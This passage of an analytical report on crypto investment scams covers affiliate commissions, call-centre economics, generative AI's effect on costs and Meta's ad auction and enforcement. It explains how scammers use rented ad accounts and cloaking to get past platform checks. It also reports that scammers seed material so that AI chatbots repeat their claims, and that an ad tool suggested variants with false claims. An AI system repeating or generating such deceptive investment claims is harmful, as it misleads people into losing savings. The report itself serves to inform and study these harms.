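In practice, a network could reduce some of these losses by paying smaller bonuses when agents take less money and employing fewer retention agents when there are fewer depositors. The example treats the wage bill as fixed. The inputs also affect one another. An ad that persuades more people to try the scheme might attract people with less money or more doubts, which would raise the number of leads but lower the conversion rate or victim value. Estimates of any gain from AI, whether in labour costs or persuasion, therefore need to include its effects through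 to the final payment, not just at the step where scammers use it.

### What can an affiliate afford to pay for a lead?

Affiliates earn their income from commission, which may be a minor cost to the call centre. An affiliate who receives $1,000 for 1 lead in 14 earns an average of $71 per lead, and loses money if the ads, landing page and cloaking cost more than that per lead.

The most an affiliate can spend on a lead depends on the victim's country. Qurium (2025) found rates of $1,350 for a Canadian depositor and $1,250 for a Spanish one, while a marketing agreement seen by amaBhungane set rates of $800 for South Africans and close to $1,100 for Canadians. At the same conversion rate, an affiliate could spend up to $96 on a Canadian lead at the $1,350 rate, but only $57 on a South African one. The networks presumably pay more for Canadians because they expect to take more from them.

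In the worked example, the call centre would still break even if each lead cost it about $325, more than four times the affiliate's ceiling. Higher advertising costs would therefore hurt affiliates first. The network could keep them in business by raising the commission, but it would do so only if it could not find the same victims for less elsewhere.

Data from *Partnërka in Crime* (Le Pochat, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) can help check whether such commissions are typical. The researchers collected data covering March 2020 to September 2024 from 23 aggregators, search engines where affiliates look for products to promote. Each listing, or offer, gives the commission and what a customer has to do before the affiliate gets paid. After removing reputable products as far as they could, the researchers had 449,891 offers from 1,165 affiliate networks, the intermediaries that recruit affiliates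 and pass on their commission.

Commissions of several hundred dollars per customer were normal for crypto investment offers but very unusual for other offers. The median commission was $582.50 for offers with "Bitcoin" in the name and $550 for those with "crypto", compared with $87.50 for casino offers and $2.60 across all offers. The customer usually had to deposit at least $250, and the commission was sometimes larger than the deposit, as in the leak.

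The leaked rate of about $1,000 is still nearly twice the public median. The median covers many countries, including poorer ones, while the Sapphire Network's clients were concentrated in richer ones such as Canada, Spain, Australia and Britain. Affiliate networks may also reserve their best offers for marketers with a record of success instead of listing them on aggregators.

Intermediaries may account for some of the difference too. Le Pochat and colleagues cite a "QuantumAI" offer that paid $600 through Algo Affiliates, one of the three largest affiliate networks in their data. Qurium lists Algo Affiliates among the Sapphire Network's suppliers. If the call centre paid such an intermediary $1,000 and the marketer who placed the ad got $600, the marketer could spend no more than about $43 on a lead. Nobody has published a contract showing that split, but it would put the ceiling for many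 ad buyers below $71.

Le Pochat and colleagues could see what merchants offered, but not which offers brought in customers or what affiliates spent to find them. The leak doesn't show this either. According to Financial Mirror, one affiliate made more than €800,000 from the network, and one of the network's call centres paid another affiliate €250,000 in nine months. These sums are revenue before advertising costs, so the affiliates' profits could be large or quite small.

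### How much did the network spend on affiliates?

The $1,000 figure can be checked against total commission, but published accounts of that total differ. Qurium found that the Sapphire Network paid affiliates at least $11 million in 12 months, and that at least 10 per cent of the stolen money went on affiliates' services. The worked example fits these findings well, since a commission of $1,000 for each of 27,000 depositors comes to $27 million, or 11 per cent of takings.

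Daily Maverick gives a much larger estimate of commission, $36 million to $50 million by January 2024 and another $11 million after that. Together these would be 19 to 25 per cent of takings. The later $11 million comes from an analysis of cryptocurrency wallets, but amaBhungane calculated the earlier sum by multiplying the number of victims by the usual prices. The earlier sum works out at $1,300 to $1,900 for each of the 27,000 victims, and the average would be higher still without those who joined after January 2024. Either the network had more depositors than the published count, or the estimate is too high. Even if commission did take a quarter of the money, the operation in the example would still make a profit of about $164,000 per thousand leads.

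One South African company in the network took in just over $12 million through its two trading platforms in 2024. From April of that year, one of its crypto wallets sent $7.5 million to the Ukrainian firm that paid the affiliates, although the company's director put its advertising costs at nearly $2 million. amaBhungane suggests that the company may have been paying for advertising across the whole network, or for something besides advertising. Either explanation is more plausible than the company spending 60 per cent of its income on leads. If either is right, a single company's accounts can't be used to work out the profit on its own victims.

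### How typical are these two networks?

The formula should apply to other call centres that buy leads from affiliates, but the numbers may not. The 1 in 14, the $1,000 and the $14,000 all come from the Sapphire Network. The published figures for A.K. Group include total takings and the number of clients, but no conversion rate. Both networks had also operated for years before their files leaked. A call centre that failed after three months would have had worse figures and been less likely to interest a whistleblower.

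Other evidence suggests that some operations earn more. Staff at the Kyiv call centre that OCCRP investigated in an earlier leak were told that it had made €65 million in sales in 2019, far more than A.K. Group made in nearly three years. *Georgian Dream and Scam Call Centers in Georgia*, by Transparency International Georgia, cites a whistleblower who said that a single active call centre takes in $50,000 to $500,000 a day. According to A.K. Group's records, its three offices together averaged about $34,000 a day. The whistleblower may have exaggerated or known only the largest centres, and the leaked accounts may be incomplete.

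GI-TOC found that a handful of criminal networks control most call centres in Ukraine, while in Georgia independent operators can apparently set up on their own. Many centres in the region also run other frauds, such as posing as bank staff or police, and may not need affiliates for these.

The formula leaves out bribes that A.K. Group may have paid for protection. GI-TOC reports that corrupt officials play a key role in Georgia's scam centres, and officials usually charge for protection. The published accounts list no such payments, so if the company made any, the profit estimated here is too high. Georgian prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the company in March 2025 but had made no further comment by the time GI-TOC published its study in April 2026, so no court had yet tested the company's accounts.

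## Which costs does generative AI cut?

In the worked example of a thousand leads, the call centre's largest cost was its staff, at roughly $150,000. The affiliate paid for the ads that brought in those leads. Generative AI can lower costs for both the call centre and the affiliate, but the published prices are mostly for fake video and voice, which were already a small expense.

### Video and voice

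The security company Kaspersky (2025) found criminals advertising fake video from $50 and fake voice messages from $30. It had earlier found prices of $300 to $20,000 a minute, so it announced that deepfakes had become 400 times cheaper. That figure comes from dividing the highest old price by the lowest new video price. Comparing the lowest prices gives a sixfold fall. Even this comparison is rough, because the old prices were per minute and the new ones are starting prices that rise with length and complexity.

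Cheap offers are also older than the announcement suggests. Sellers were offering fraudulent video for $20 a minute in June 2020, according to research by the security firm Recorded Future that the trade publication Biometric Update described. Those videos were presumably crude, so what buyers get may have changed more than the price. The services Kaspersky found work in real time, and TrendAI's *Deepfake It 'til You Make It* concludes that criminals can now make highly convincing fakes with very little effort or expertise. Voice cloning is cheaper still. Group-IB, another security firm, found services for less than $10 a month, according to Biometric Update. These companies sell protection against fraud, and an advertised price does not prove that anyone paid it.

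Suppose an affiliate needs ten one-minute videos to attract a thousand leads, 71 of whom deposit money. If the cost of each video fell from $300 to $50, the affiliate would save $2,500, or about $35 per depositor. For each depositor, the affiliate earns a commission of $1,000 and the call centre makes a profit of about $3,600. Even if the affiliate passed on the whole saving, the call centre's profit per depositor would rise by only 1 per cent.

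At $20,000 a minute, ten videos would have cost nearly three times the commission on those leads, so no affiliate could have afforded them. The realistic alternative was a photograph with invented quotations, which cost almost nothing. An AI-generated endorsement costs slightly more than that, and is worth the extra money only if it brings in more or better leads.

### Replacing a removed ad

Cheap production matters more when an affiliate needs many versions of an ad. *How crypto investment scammers peddle celebrity deepfakes online with ease* (Cavaglieri, 2025) describes Facebook ads that the British consumer organisation Which? found in July 2025. The ads stayed up for two days and led to an invented BBC story about the financial journalist Martin Lewis. Earlier in the year, a reader had reported a very similar scam with different presenters. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission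 (ASIC), which regulates financial services, says that some ads appear only briefly before they are taken down, and scammers then repost them with a different appearance.

If an ad survives for two days and its replacement takes two days to make, the affiliate has an ad running half the time. Cutting the replacement time to an hour raises that to about 98 per cent and lets the affiliate reach nearly twice as many people, even if the price of a video stays the same. A well-organised affiliate could get much of this benefit without AI by preparing several ads in advance. Affiliates also need an advertising account, which AI does not supply. The account behind the Martin Lewis ads had last posted in 2021, and Which? thought scammers had probably taken it over.

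Cavaglieri cites the research firm Fenimore Harper, which counted more than 250 ads on Meta's platforms in one month from a campaign that used the face of Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister. The ads cost £21,000 to run, or about £84 (a little over $100) each, and reached up to 891,834 people. At $300 a video, making a separate video for each ad would have cost nearly three times as much as the advertising space, but at $50 it would have cost only about half as much. The advertisers may have made fewer than 250 videos, since one clip can serve many ads, but a lower price makes it practical to test more versions and discard each one sooner.

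### Translation and small markets

Before generative AI, scammers reached victims in less widely spoken languages such as Swedish, as in Ingrid Hernvall's case. But someone had to translate each ad, and the call centre needed agents who could speak with the people who responded.

The best description of how scammers now translate comes from romance-led frauds in Southeast Asia. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors who had worked in scam compounds. Interviews from late 2024 onward also covered AI, and all 34 people interviewed then said they had used a commercial chatbot daily. Workers pasted in a draft or a victim's messages, and the chatbot translated, polished the tone or suggested a reply. They could write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian.

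A UN Office on Drugs and Crime report, covered by Fortune (2026), says that AI translation lets scam centres target victims in many languages at once. Europol, the EU's police agency, made a similar assessment in 2025, according to MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats*.

AI could draw scammers into small markets by reducing the fixed cost of translation. Suppose translating an ad, a fake article and a landing page costs $1,000. An affiliate who expects 1,000 leads, worth about $71,000 in commission, can ignore that expense. One who expects 50 leads from a small country, worth about $3,500, would spend more than a quarter of that income on translation. If translation costs almost nothing, the smaller campaign becomes worth trying. The evidence above doesn't show that this has happened, because the six languages in the interviews all have many millions of speakers.

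The phone call then becomes the obstacle. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's annual assessment of internet crime, says advertising on very large platforms helps criminals get past geographic and linguistic barriers. But an ad in fluent Slovene is of little use to a call centre without a Slovene speaker, unless the agent can work by text or software can handle the call.

### Websites that survive a search

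Fake trading platforms were already cheap. A trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a replica cost a little over $200, with versions for laptop, tablet and phone. In August 2025, ASIC reported that scammers could launch a convincing investment site "in minutes" with ready-made templates and plug-in chatbots.

Criminals can mass-produce fraudulent websites from templates, without generative AI. Jacqueline Burns Koven, head of cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, told a US Senate committee that criminals had used a kit with hundreds of templates to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites in 20 days (*Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, 2026). The kit was for phishing, the theft of passwords and card details through fake messages and sites, rather than investment scams.

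AI helps scammers more with the writing that surrounds a site. In September 2026, ASIC warned that scammers were using generative AI to create "vast networks of deepfake websites and endorsements", and that a quick online search was no longer enough to check an investment. The scammers invent a brand, often with unusual words in its name or advertising, and publish news articles, reviews and websites that support it. Because the brand is new, someone who searches for it may find little except what the scammers have written. According to *An AI investment scam journey*, on ASIC's consumer site Moneysmart, scammers also design this material to appear in AI-generated answers, so a cautious person who asks a chatbot about the brand could get the scammers' own account of it.

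Before generative AI, a gang needed people to write the articles and reviews, which made sense only for a brand that would last. But the call-centre networks had to replace their brands whenever regulators issued warnings about them. AI could give each new brand a convincing history from its first day. ASIC has published neither prices nor a count of such networks, so the size of this saving is unknown. The saving also can't be very recent, because fake news pages and reviews have supported these scams for years.

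According to ASIC, Australians told Scamwatch they lost A$7.4 million in the year to June 2026 to scams that used the most frequently impersonated public figures, including the prime minister, Anthony Albanese. That is about 4 per cent of the A$172.2 million in investment losses reported to Scamwatch in 2025. The share is a minimum because it covers only those public figures and only the victims who mentioned them.

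### What the 19,400 removals measure

ASIC announced with the warning that it had removed more than 19,400 online scams in the year to June 2026, up 182 per cent from 6,915. This figure measures ASIC's activity, so it can rise because there are more scams, ASIC looks harder, or each scam uses more websites.

ASIC's announcements contain enough detail to reconstruct most of the figures for the two earlier years. The rounded figures in the table are calculated from ASIC's totals and percentage changes.

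| Removed by ASIC | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment platforms | 5,500 | 2,800 | 7,051 |
| Cryptocurrency investment scams | 600 | 2,400 | 3,106 |
| Phishing links | 1,000 | 1,450 | 5,476 |
| Everything else | Very few | Under 300 | 3,800 |
| Total | 7,100 | 6,915 | 19,400 |

Removals did not grow between the first two years, although scammers already had generative AI. They nearly tripled in the third year, but ASIC extended its removal service to social media ads in August 2025, two months after that year began. Those ads probably make up much of the "everything else" category, which accounts for 28 per cent of the increase. Phishing links account for another 32 per cent, and many of them may have nothing to do with investments. The two investment categories together roughly doubled, from 5,200 to 10,200, but the previous year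 was low. Compared with the year to June 2024, they rose by about 65 per cent.

In calendar 2025, ASIC removed 90 per cent more phishing and investment scam websites than in 2024. Over the same period, losses to investment scams fell by 11.4 per cent to A$837.7 million, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2026), which combines reports from police, banks and other bodies. Total scam reports fell by 2.7 per cent. Successful removals could have helped to lower the losses, so the fall does not prove that there were fewer attempts.

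Some other Australian data do point to growth. The ACCC, the consumer regulator that runs the Anti-Scam Centre, found that reports of online scams in which someone lost money rose by 31.8 per cent in 2025, and the losses rose by 21 per cent. These figures cover every kind of online scam, and growth was modest for the scams closest to this report's subject. ASIC (2025) had removed more than 330 websites with celebrity images so far that year, 25 per cent more than in the same period of 2024.

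Wider enforcement therefore probably explains a large part of the 182 per cent. ASIC relies on a contractor that searches for scam sites and ads around the clock, but it does not publish how much the contractor searched each year, so outsiders cannot separate the causes exactly. Cheaper websites may explain some of the rest. If AI lets a gang build ten supporting sites for each fake platform instead of two, removals can rise several times over while the number of scams stays the same.

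### Calls and chats

AI could save scammers the most on labour. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* argues that it already has. A scam network used to need a trained person who could hold each long conversation in the victim's language, which limited how many victims it could handle. The article says generative AI removed that limit.

The Next Web's main evidence is the Chainalysis data that Burns Koven presented to the Senate. Scams that had used cryptocurrency to pay sellers of AI tools took an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for other scams. They also received about nine times as many payments a day (35.1 compared with 3.89). The Next Web concludes that the same operation was reaching more people and persuading more of them to pay.

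However, the data compare different operations, and large gangs are more likely to buy AI tools, so size may explain the difference. Another result in the testimony makes this explanation more plausible. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective in dollar terms than ordinary scams, and the accounts themselves are unlikely to have multiplied anyone's income by that much. The daily figures also suggest that the AI-linked scams handled more payments without getting much more from each. Dividing median daily revenue by average daily payments gives about $138 per payment with AI and $133 without. This check is crude because it mixes medians and averages, but the result fits an effect on volume better than one on persuasion.

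In direct accounts of scam work, AI assists workers more than it replaces them. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87 per cent of the staff found victims and won their trust through scripted text conversations. Software could plausibly take over much of that work. Some insiders described pilots in which one worker used AI to answer several victims at once, but fewer than 35 per cent of those asked about AI mentioned such experiments. Nobody reported a fully automated scam, or even a fully automated trust-building stage. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers still cost less than using an AI model. Senior staff kept the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, for themselves because they thought a mistake there could waste weeks of work.

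Those findings apply only partly to the call centres behind fake-celebrity ads. Agents in Tbilisi earned wages and sometimes very large bonuses, so replacing them would save more than replacing people held by force. But they worked by phone, so software that replaced them would have to answer quickly and sound natural. Europol reports that criminals increasingly use voice chatbots to screen large numbers of victims before passing them to human operators, and that AI writes scripts for call-centre staff. Screening is close to what a conversion agent does on the first call. Europol does not say how many call centres use such chatbots, and it describes AI that plans and carries out a fraud by itself as still developing.

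Employment in scam centres has not visibly fallen either. An Interpol official quoted in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in South-East Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) had seen no reduction in trafficking into the centres, but expected the number of "worker bees" to decline over time. The humanitarian experts in Fortune (2025) also thought AI might soon replace the workers.

If they prove right, profit would rise far more than it would from cheap video. Halving the wage bill in the worked example would save $75,000 per thousand leads and raise profit by about 30 per cent. That gain would disappear if victim value fell by 14 per cent because software was worse than people at getting victims to pay again. Nearly all the money comes from follow-up payments, so a call centre has good reason to automate the first call and keep its best retention agents, even though a small trial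 by Gressel and colleagues suggests that chatbots can win people's trust.

Lower wages would also make poorer victims worth pursuing. If its wage bill halved, the call centre in the example would break even at an average of about $3,700 per depositor, down from $4,900. It could then be profitable to call back many people whom agents now drop after one call, such as the 21-year-old in Qurium's account.

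## How do the ads reach the people most likely to pay?

An affiliate who earns about $71 per lead has to find people who will leave a phone number on a scam page, but doesn't know in advance who they are. The scammers first narrow the audience by choosing a country and a celebrity. Meta then does much of the searching, because it puts scam ads through the same auction as ordinary ads.

### The auction

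An advertiser on Facebook sets a budget, describes the people who may see the ad, and picks the result it wants, such as a click, a purchase or a completed contact form. It can also set the most it will pay for that result. When one of those people opens the app, the ad competes with others for space on the screen. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a guide for advertisers, explains that the company calculates an "effective bid" from the advertiser's offer and the probability of getting the result. In its simplest form:

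Effective bid = price offered per result × probability that this person produces it

Suppose an affiliate bids $50 per lead. Its effective bid is 5 cents for showing the ad to someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance of filling in the form, and half a cent for someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance. If a shoe shop's effective bid is 2 cents for both people, the first person sees the scam ad and the second sees the shoe ad. The scam ad therefore reaches the person more likely to fill in the form, even though the affiliate knows nothing about either of them.

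Clicks influence later ad auctions because Meta tries to match ads to people's interests. Its staff noted in internal documents that a person who clicks on one scam ad tends to be shown more of them. Reuters obtained the documents and began reporting on them in November 2025, in a Pulitzer-winning series that the Pulitzer Prizes website reprints. Annika Gustafson thought the ad she saw was a hoax but looked anyway. Someone who did the same today would probably see more such ads.

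People likely to fill in a form are not necessarily likely to hand over their savings. In the leaked call-centre records, only about 1 in 14 leads made a deposit, and nearly all the money came from people who deposited more than once. Advertisers can ask Meta to look for buyers or high-value customers instead, but nobody has published evidence that scam affiliates do so. Much of the selection therefore happens later, when an agent asks about salary and savings on the phone.

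### What Meta did with a suspected scammer

Before the bidding, Meta's automated systems also estimate how likely an advertiser is to be committing fraud. According to the documents seen by Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only when that estimate reached 95 per cent. Likely scammers below the threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more than other advertisers to win the same auction. Meta introduced these "penalty bids" in 2024, and staff called them a centrepiece of its work against scams.

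If Meta's estimates are accurate, nine in ten advertisers with a fraud score of 90 per cent are frauds, and all ten stay on the platform. At the 95 per cent threshold for a ban, Meta leaves about 19 fraudulent advertisers on the platform for every honest one it avoids banning.

A penalty bid first removes the viewers least likely to respond. Suppose Meta halves the effective bid of the affiliate in the example. For someone with a 1 in 2,000 chance of responding, the bid falls from 2.5 cents to 1.25 cents, which is below the shoe shop's 2 cents, so that person now sees the shoe ad. For someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the bid falls from 5 cents to 2.5 cents, which still wins, so that person still sees the scam ad. The number of leads would therefore fall by a smaller percentage than the number of times the ad appears.

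The affiliate could also offer more, up to the $71 a lead brings in, and the call centre could afford to raise its commission. Nobody has published the size of the penalty, so we don't know how many scams it made unprofitable. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. Meta made up part of the lost revenue by earning more from each scam ad it still sold.

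In at least one case, Meta applied the penalty when it might have banned the advertiser. Beijing Tengze Technology was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers when staff found that more than half of its ads broke the rules against deceptive practices. Meta charged the company more and kept it as a customer, though Meta says it later cut ties. Reuters went to look for the company's headquarters, but the listed address, in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, did not exist.

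Other rules were lenient too. Meta blocked a small advertiser only after flagging it at least eight times for financial fraud, and some big spenders got more than 500 strikes without losing their accounts. Some scams apparently broke no rule. In April 2025, a few months before Judy Skene saw a deepfake of Mark Carney, Meta staff found $250,000 worth of crypto scam ads from an account posing as Canada's prime minister. According to an internal note, current policies "would not flag this account". Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

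### How much money was at stake

In December 2024, Meta staff estimated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. This figure must count every showing of an ad, including repeats. A separate document put the income from these ads at about $7 billion a year, or roughly $1.30 per thousand showings.

At that price, an affiliate who earns $71 per lead could break even on advertising if only one showing in 55,000 produced a lead. But that price is an average across every kind of scam, and it includes many countries where ads are cheap. The ads with Keir Starmer's face cost about $31 per thousand people reached, so at the same commission their buyers would have needed a lead from about one in every 2,300 people to break even.

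Meta also projected that about 10 per cent of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from a wider group of ads that included scams, illegal gambling and banned medical products. Ads that staff said carried "higher legal risk", the category closest to fake-celebrity ads, brought in $3.5 billion every six months, according to Reuters. This category included ads that falsely claimed to represent a public figure or brand. Staff expected penalties of up to $1 billion and noted that the income almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators.

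In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, or about $135 million. This limit included income lost by blocking honest advertisers, and was less than 4 per cent of what Meta was earning from the ads with higher legal risk. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

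The $135 million limit may have been looser than it sounds. When Meta removes a scam ad, the next bidder takes the space, so Meta loses only the difference between the two prices. If staff counted the cost this way, they could have removed scam ads worth far more than $135 million. This reading is more plausible because Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, a much larger drop than 0.15 per cent of revenue.

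Meta disputes the 10 per cent estimate. Stone called it "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had later arrived at a lower number but declined to give it. Meta told Platformer only that fraud made up less than 10 per cent of revenue (*Meta has a scam problem*). Stone's objection is reasonable for a projection that covers so many kinds of ad, but it is weaker against the $7 billion figure, which staff attributed to ads with clear signs of fraud.

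Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025. Neither number measures losses. Reports can fall because people see fewer scams or because they have given up reporting them. Users had reason to give up, since Meta's safety staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scammers who sent messages.

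Platformer suggests that Meta does worse than its peers, citing Google's removal of 415 million scam ads in 2024. But removal counts are as ambiguous here as they were for ASIC, and Platformer itself points out that no platform publishes what share of its ads are scams.

In December 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to protect users from millions of scam ads, which had appeared billions of times in the EU (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The tactics it said Meta had not properly assessed included the use of AI-generated public figures who appear to have profited from an investment. Meta can still reply, and a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

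### The crackdown on Chinese advertisers

Meta's business in China is the best evidence that it could reduce scam ads. The Chinese government blocks Facebook but lets companies advertise on it to people abroad, and those companies spent more than $18 billion with Meta in 2024. Meta staff calculated that about 19 per cent of the money came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned ads. Meta set up a special anti-fraud team, and the share fell to 9 per cent in the second half of 2024.

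Meta then told the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. According to Reuters, a late-2024 document attributes the pause to an "Integrity Strategy pivot" and a follow-up from "Zuck" (Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive). Meta also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, banned ads had risen back to about 16 per cent of its Chinese revenue. Stone said the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

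The share fell when Meta tightened enforcement and rose again when Meta relaxed it, so coincidence is unlikely. But Meta changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. The figures also measure Meta's revenue rather than victims' losses, and some scammers may have moved to accounts outside China during the crackdown.

Meta's sales system in China helps explain why the ads came back so quickly. Meta relies on 11 large agencies, which recruit smaller agencies to deal with advertisers. When an automated system flagged an ad from one of the large agencies, Meta left the ad running until an employee reviewed it, which could take days. Staff recognised that this gave scammers enough time to reach a huge audience.

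In May 2025, Meta staff identified 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with this protection. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, another said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The team proposed closing accounts that brought in only $2.8 million a month, and expected the advertisers to return through other accounts.

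In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, says a platform could measure how often each agency's ads break the rules and drop the worst agencies. Early in 2025, Meta had begun a milder version of this, cutting the commission of agencies that brought in too many bad ads. The ads that staff found in May suggest that the cuts had not changed many agencies' behaviour.

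### A reporter buys scam ads

People outside China can also get access to these protected accounts. In November 2025, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz told three smaller agencies that he intended to break Meta's rules. He still rented accounts through all three, which charged him a slightly higher commission.

Horwitz's ads showed cash and cryptocurrency raining down on a man at a computer, and asked whether viewers wanted to make 10 per cent a week, which compounds to more than 14,000 per cent a year. The first ads went live within 20 minutes. They reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil, and drew well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries. He could not target users in Taiwan or Singapore, where the law requires advertiser verification. He told the people who replied that he was a reporter and that the offer was too good to be true.

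Horwitz had planned to spend about $300. If he spent all of it, each inquiry cost about $8, and an affiliate could have broken even by turning only one inquiry in eight into a lead worth $71. This probably overstates how easily an affiliate could break even, because some inquiries may have come from India and Brazil, where leads are likely to be worth less. The ads also did not use a celebrity's face, so Horwitz did not test whether Meta would have caught a synthetic endorsement.

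The rented accounts seem to have made a difference. In an earlier test without a protected agency, Horwitz found that Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately.

### What the scammers choose

Scammers choose the country first, since it determines the commission, the language and which celebrities people will recognise. In *Tell of Spring*, Lundstrom and Harper investigated pages aimed at the Philippines, France and Quebec in the spring of 2024 and attributed them to a single affiliate. Filipinos saw an imitation of the Philippine Daily Inquirer with a story about Raffy Tulfo, a politician and media personality. In Quebec, Facebook ads featured the television personality Normand Brathwaite and led to imitations of local newspapers.

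Some of the pages detected the visitor's country and showed the form in the local language. At different times that spring, the affiliate sent people's details to three affiliate networks, so losing one buyer would not have ended the campaign. The affiliate also published articles on Medium, a blogging platform, apparently so that people would find them through Google. Those readers could become leads without seeing a paid ad.

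Cloaking also depends on recognising the visitor. Consultants Meta hired to study its Chinese business found that technology firms in China sold tools for disguising fraudulent ads as harmless ones. Cloaking makes landing-page checks unreliable, which is a good reason to assess the advertiser as well as the ad. But Horwitz's ads openly offered an impossible return and still ran, so scammers may not always need cloaking.

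Some scammers also target older people. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* describes ads, often targeted at seniors, that used deepfakes of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and other well-known figures to promote government benefits that do not exist. These ads offered no investment, but they used the same kind of fake endorsement. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Report* (2025) counts 63 such advertisers, who spent $49 million on more than 150,000 ads. Some spent over $1 million before Meta disabled their accounts.

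When older people see more scam ads, the advertiser may have targeted them, or Meta's system may have shown them the ads more often. Ali, Goetzen and colleagues (2023), in *Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook*, tried to separate these two explanations. Between November 2021 and September 2022, 132 American Facebook users each used a browser extension for three months. It recorded the ads each person saw and the audience the advertiser had requested.

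Eighty per cent of all showings of deceptive ads went to 36 participants, while the same share of ordinary ad showings went to 60. Deceptive ads made up less than 1 per cent of what the younger comparison group saw and about one percentage point more of what people born before 1980 saw, which is a large relative difference.

Advertisers caused some of this by including older people in the audience for deceptive ads more often than for ordinary ones. But 22 per cent of all problematic ads, a broader category that includes clickbait and some lawful financial products, had no specific targeting. Differences between demographic groups persisted among untargeted ads, so Ali and colleagues concluded that Meta's delivery system was partly responsible. A ban on age targeting in investment ads might therefore do less than its supporters hope.

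The study is limited because only 44 participants were born before 1980, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and data collection ended before ChatGPT was released.

Scammers can select targets most precisely without any ad, when one call centre buys another's list of past victims and phones them. A previous payment is much stronger evidence that someone may pay again than a click is, though the person also has less money left.

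Scammers might also use such lists to place ads. About a quarter of the ads that Ali and colleagues recorded relied on the advertiser's own data, such as phone numbers or records of who had visited a website. The researchers could not see whose details these were, so they could not tell whether any belonged to past victims.

### What does generative AI add?

Generative AI makes local versions of an ad cheaper, and it could also improve targeting by giving the auction many variants to choose from. When Horwitz placed his ads, Meta's own Advantage+ feature suggested ten AI-generated variants, with invented people of different ethnicities and lines such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta proposed that he approve them all so that it could test them and spend his money on the most successful. He declined, partly because some of the claims were false.

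Zuckerberg has talked about testing 4,000 versions of an ad this way. In October 2026, Rhode Island sued Meta, alleging that the company helped create scam ads and profited from them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*).

A small campaign would gain little from so many versions. If Horwitz had accepted the ten variants, each would have received about ten clicks in four days, too few to distinguish a better ad from a lucky one. The average fake Starmer ad cost a little over $100 to run, which buys only a handful of leads. Large campaigns have far more data to learn from. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had together been bringing the company $67 million a month. Meta can presumably also use results from similar ads to predict how a new one will do, which would help smaller advertisers.

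AI may also help scammers stay in the ad auction. The consultants who studied Meta's Chinese business found that advertisers used AI to make fake documents in case Meta checked their identity. The European Commission criticised Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that scammers had set up to post large numbers of ads, often automatically, though ordinary software can automate this without generative AI.

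No published study measures how much generative AI improves targeting. The data from Ali and colleagues are too old to show this, and the Meta estimates that Reuters reported do not separate AI-made ads from others. The Tech Transparency Project counted scam advertisers but had no comparison group, so its count can't show whether deepfakes reached more susceptible people than other ads did.

Researchers outside Meta often rely on its Ad Library, a public database of the ads on its platforms, but it has become a less reliable measure of scams. Reuters found that Meta staff in 2024 repeatedly ran the searches they thought Japanese regulators were using and deleted the scam ads that came up. They later did the same for other countries. Stone said this was not misleading, because the ads also disappeared from Facebook and Instagram. But scam ads that did not match those searches could stay up,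 so a researcher who used the same keywords would underestimate how many remained.

Meta could test whether AI-made variants of scam ads produce more leads, because it already knows which ads its own AI tools helped to make, who saw them and who clicked. It could compare scam ads with and without these variants, at the same budget and in the same country. It would need deposit records from banks or the scammers to find out whether those leads were also more likely to pay.

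## Do AI-made endorsements get more people to pay?

No published test measures whether a deepfaked celebrity gets more people to pay than an older kind of fake, such as a photograph with invented quotations. There are experiments on related questions, and some payment records.

A victim clicks on the ad, leaves contact details, makes a first deposit and then pays in more. The fake endorsement mainly affects whether people click and leave their details. After that, the victim deals with an agent, so AI matters at that stage only if it helps the agent or does the agent's job.

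| Step | Best evidence that AI raises the conversion rate | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the ad to clicking | One experiment with scam posts and two with phishing messages, none with a fake celebrity | Weak |
| Clicking to leaving details | None | No evidence |
| Leaving details to first deposit | A week-long chat experiment with 22 people and no money at stake | Weak |
| First deposit to later deposits | Crypto payment records that compare different operations | Very weak |

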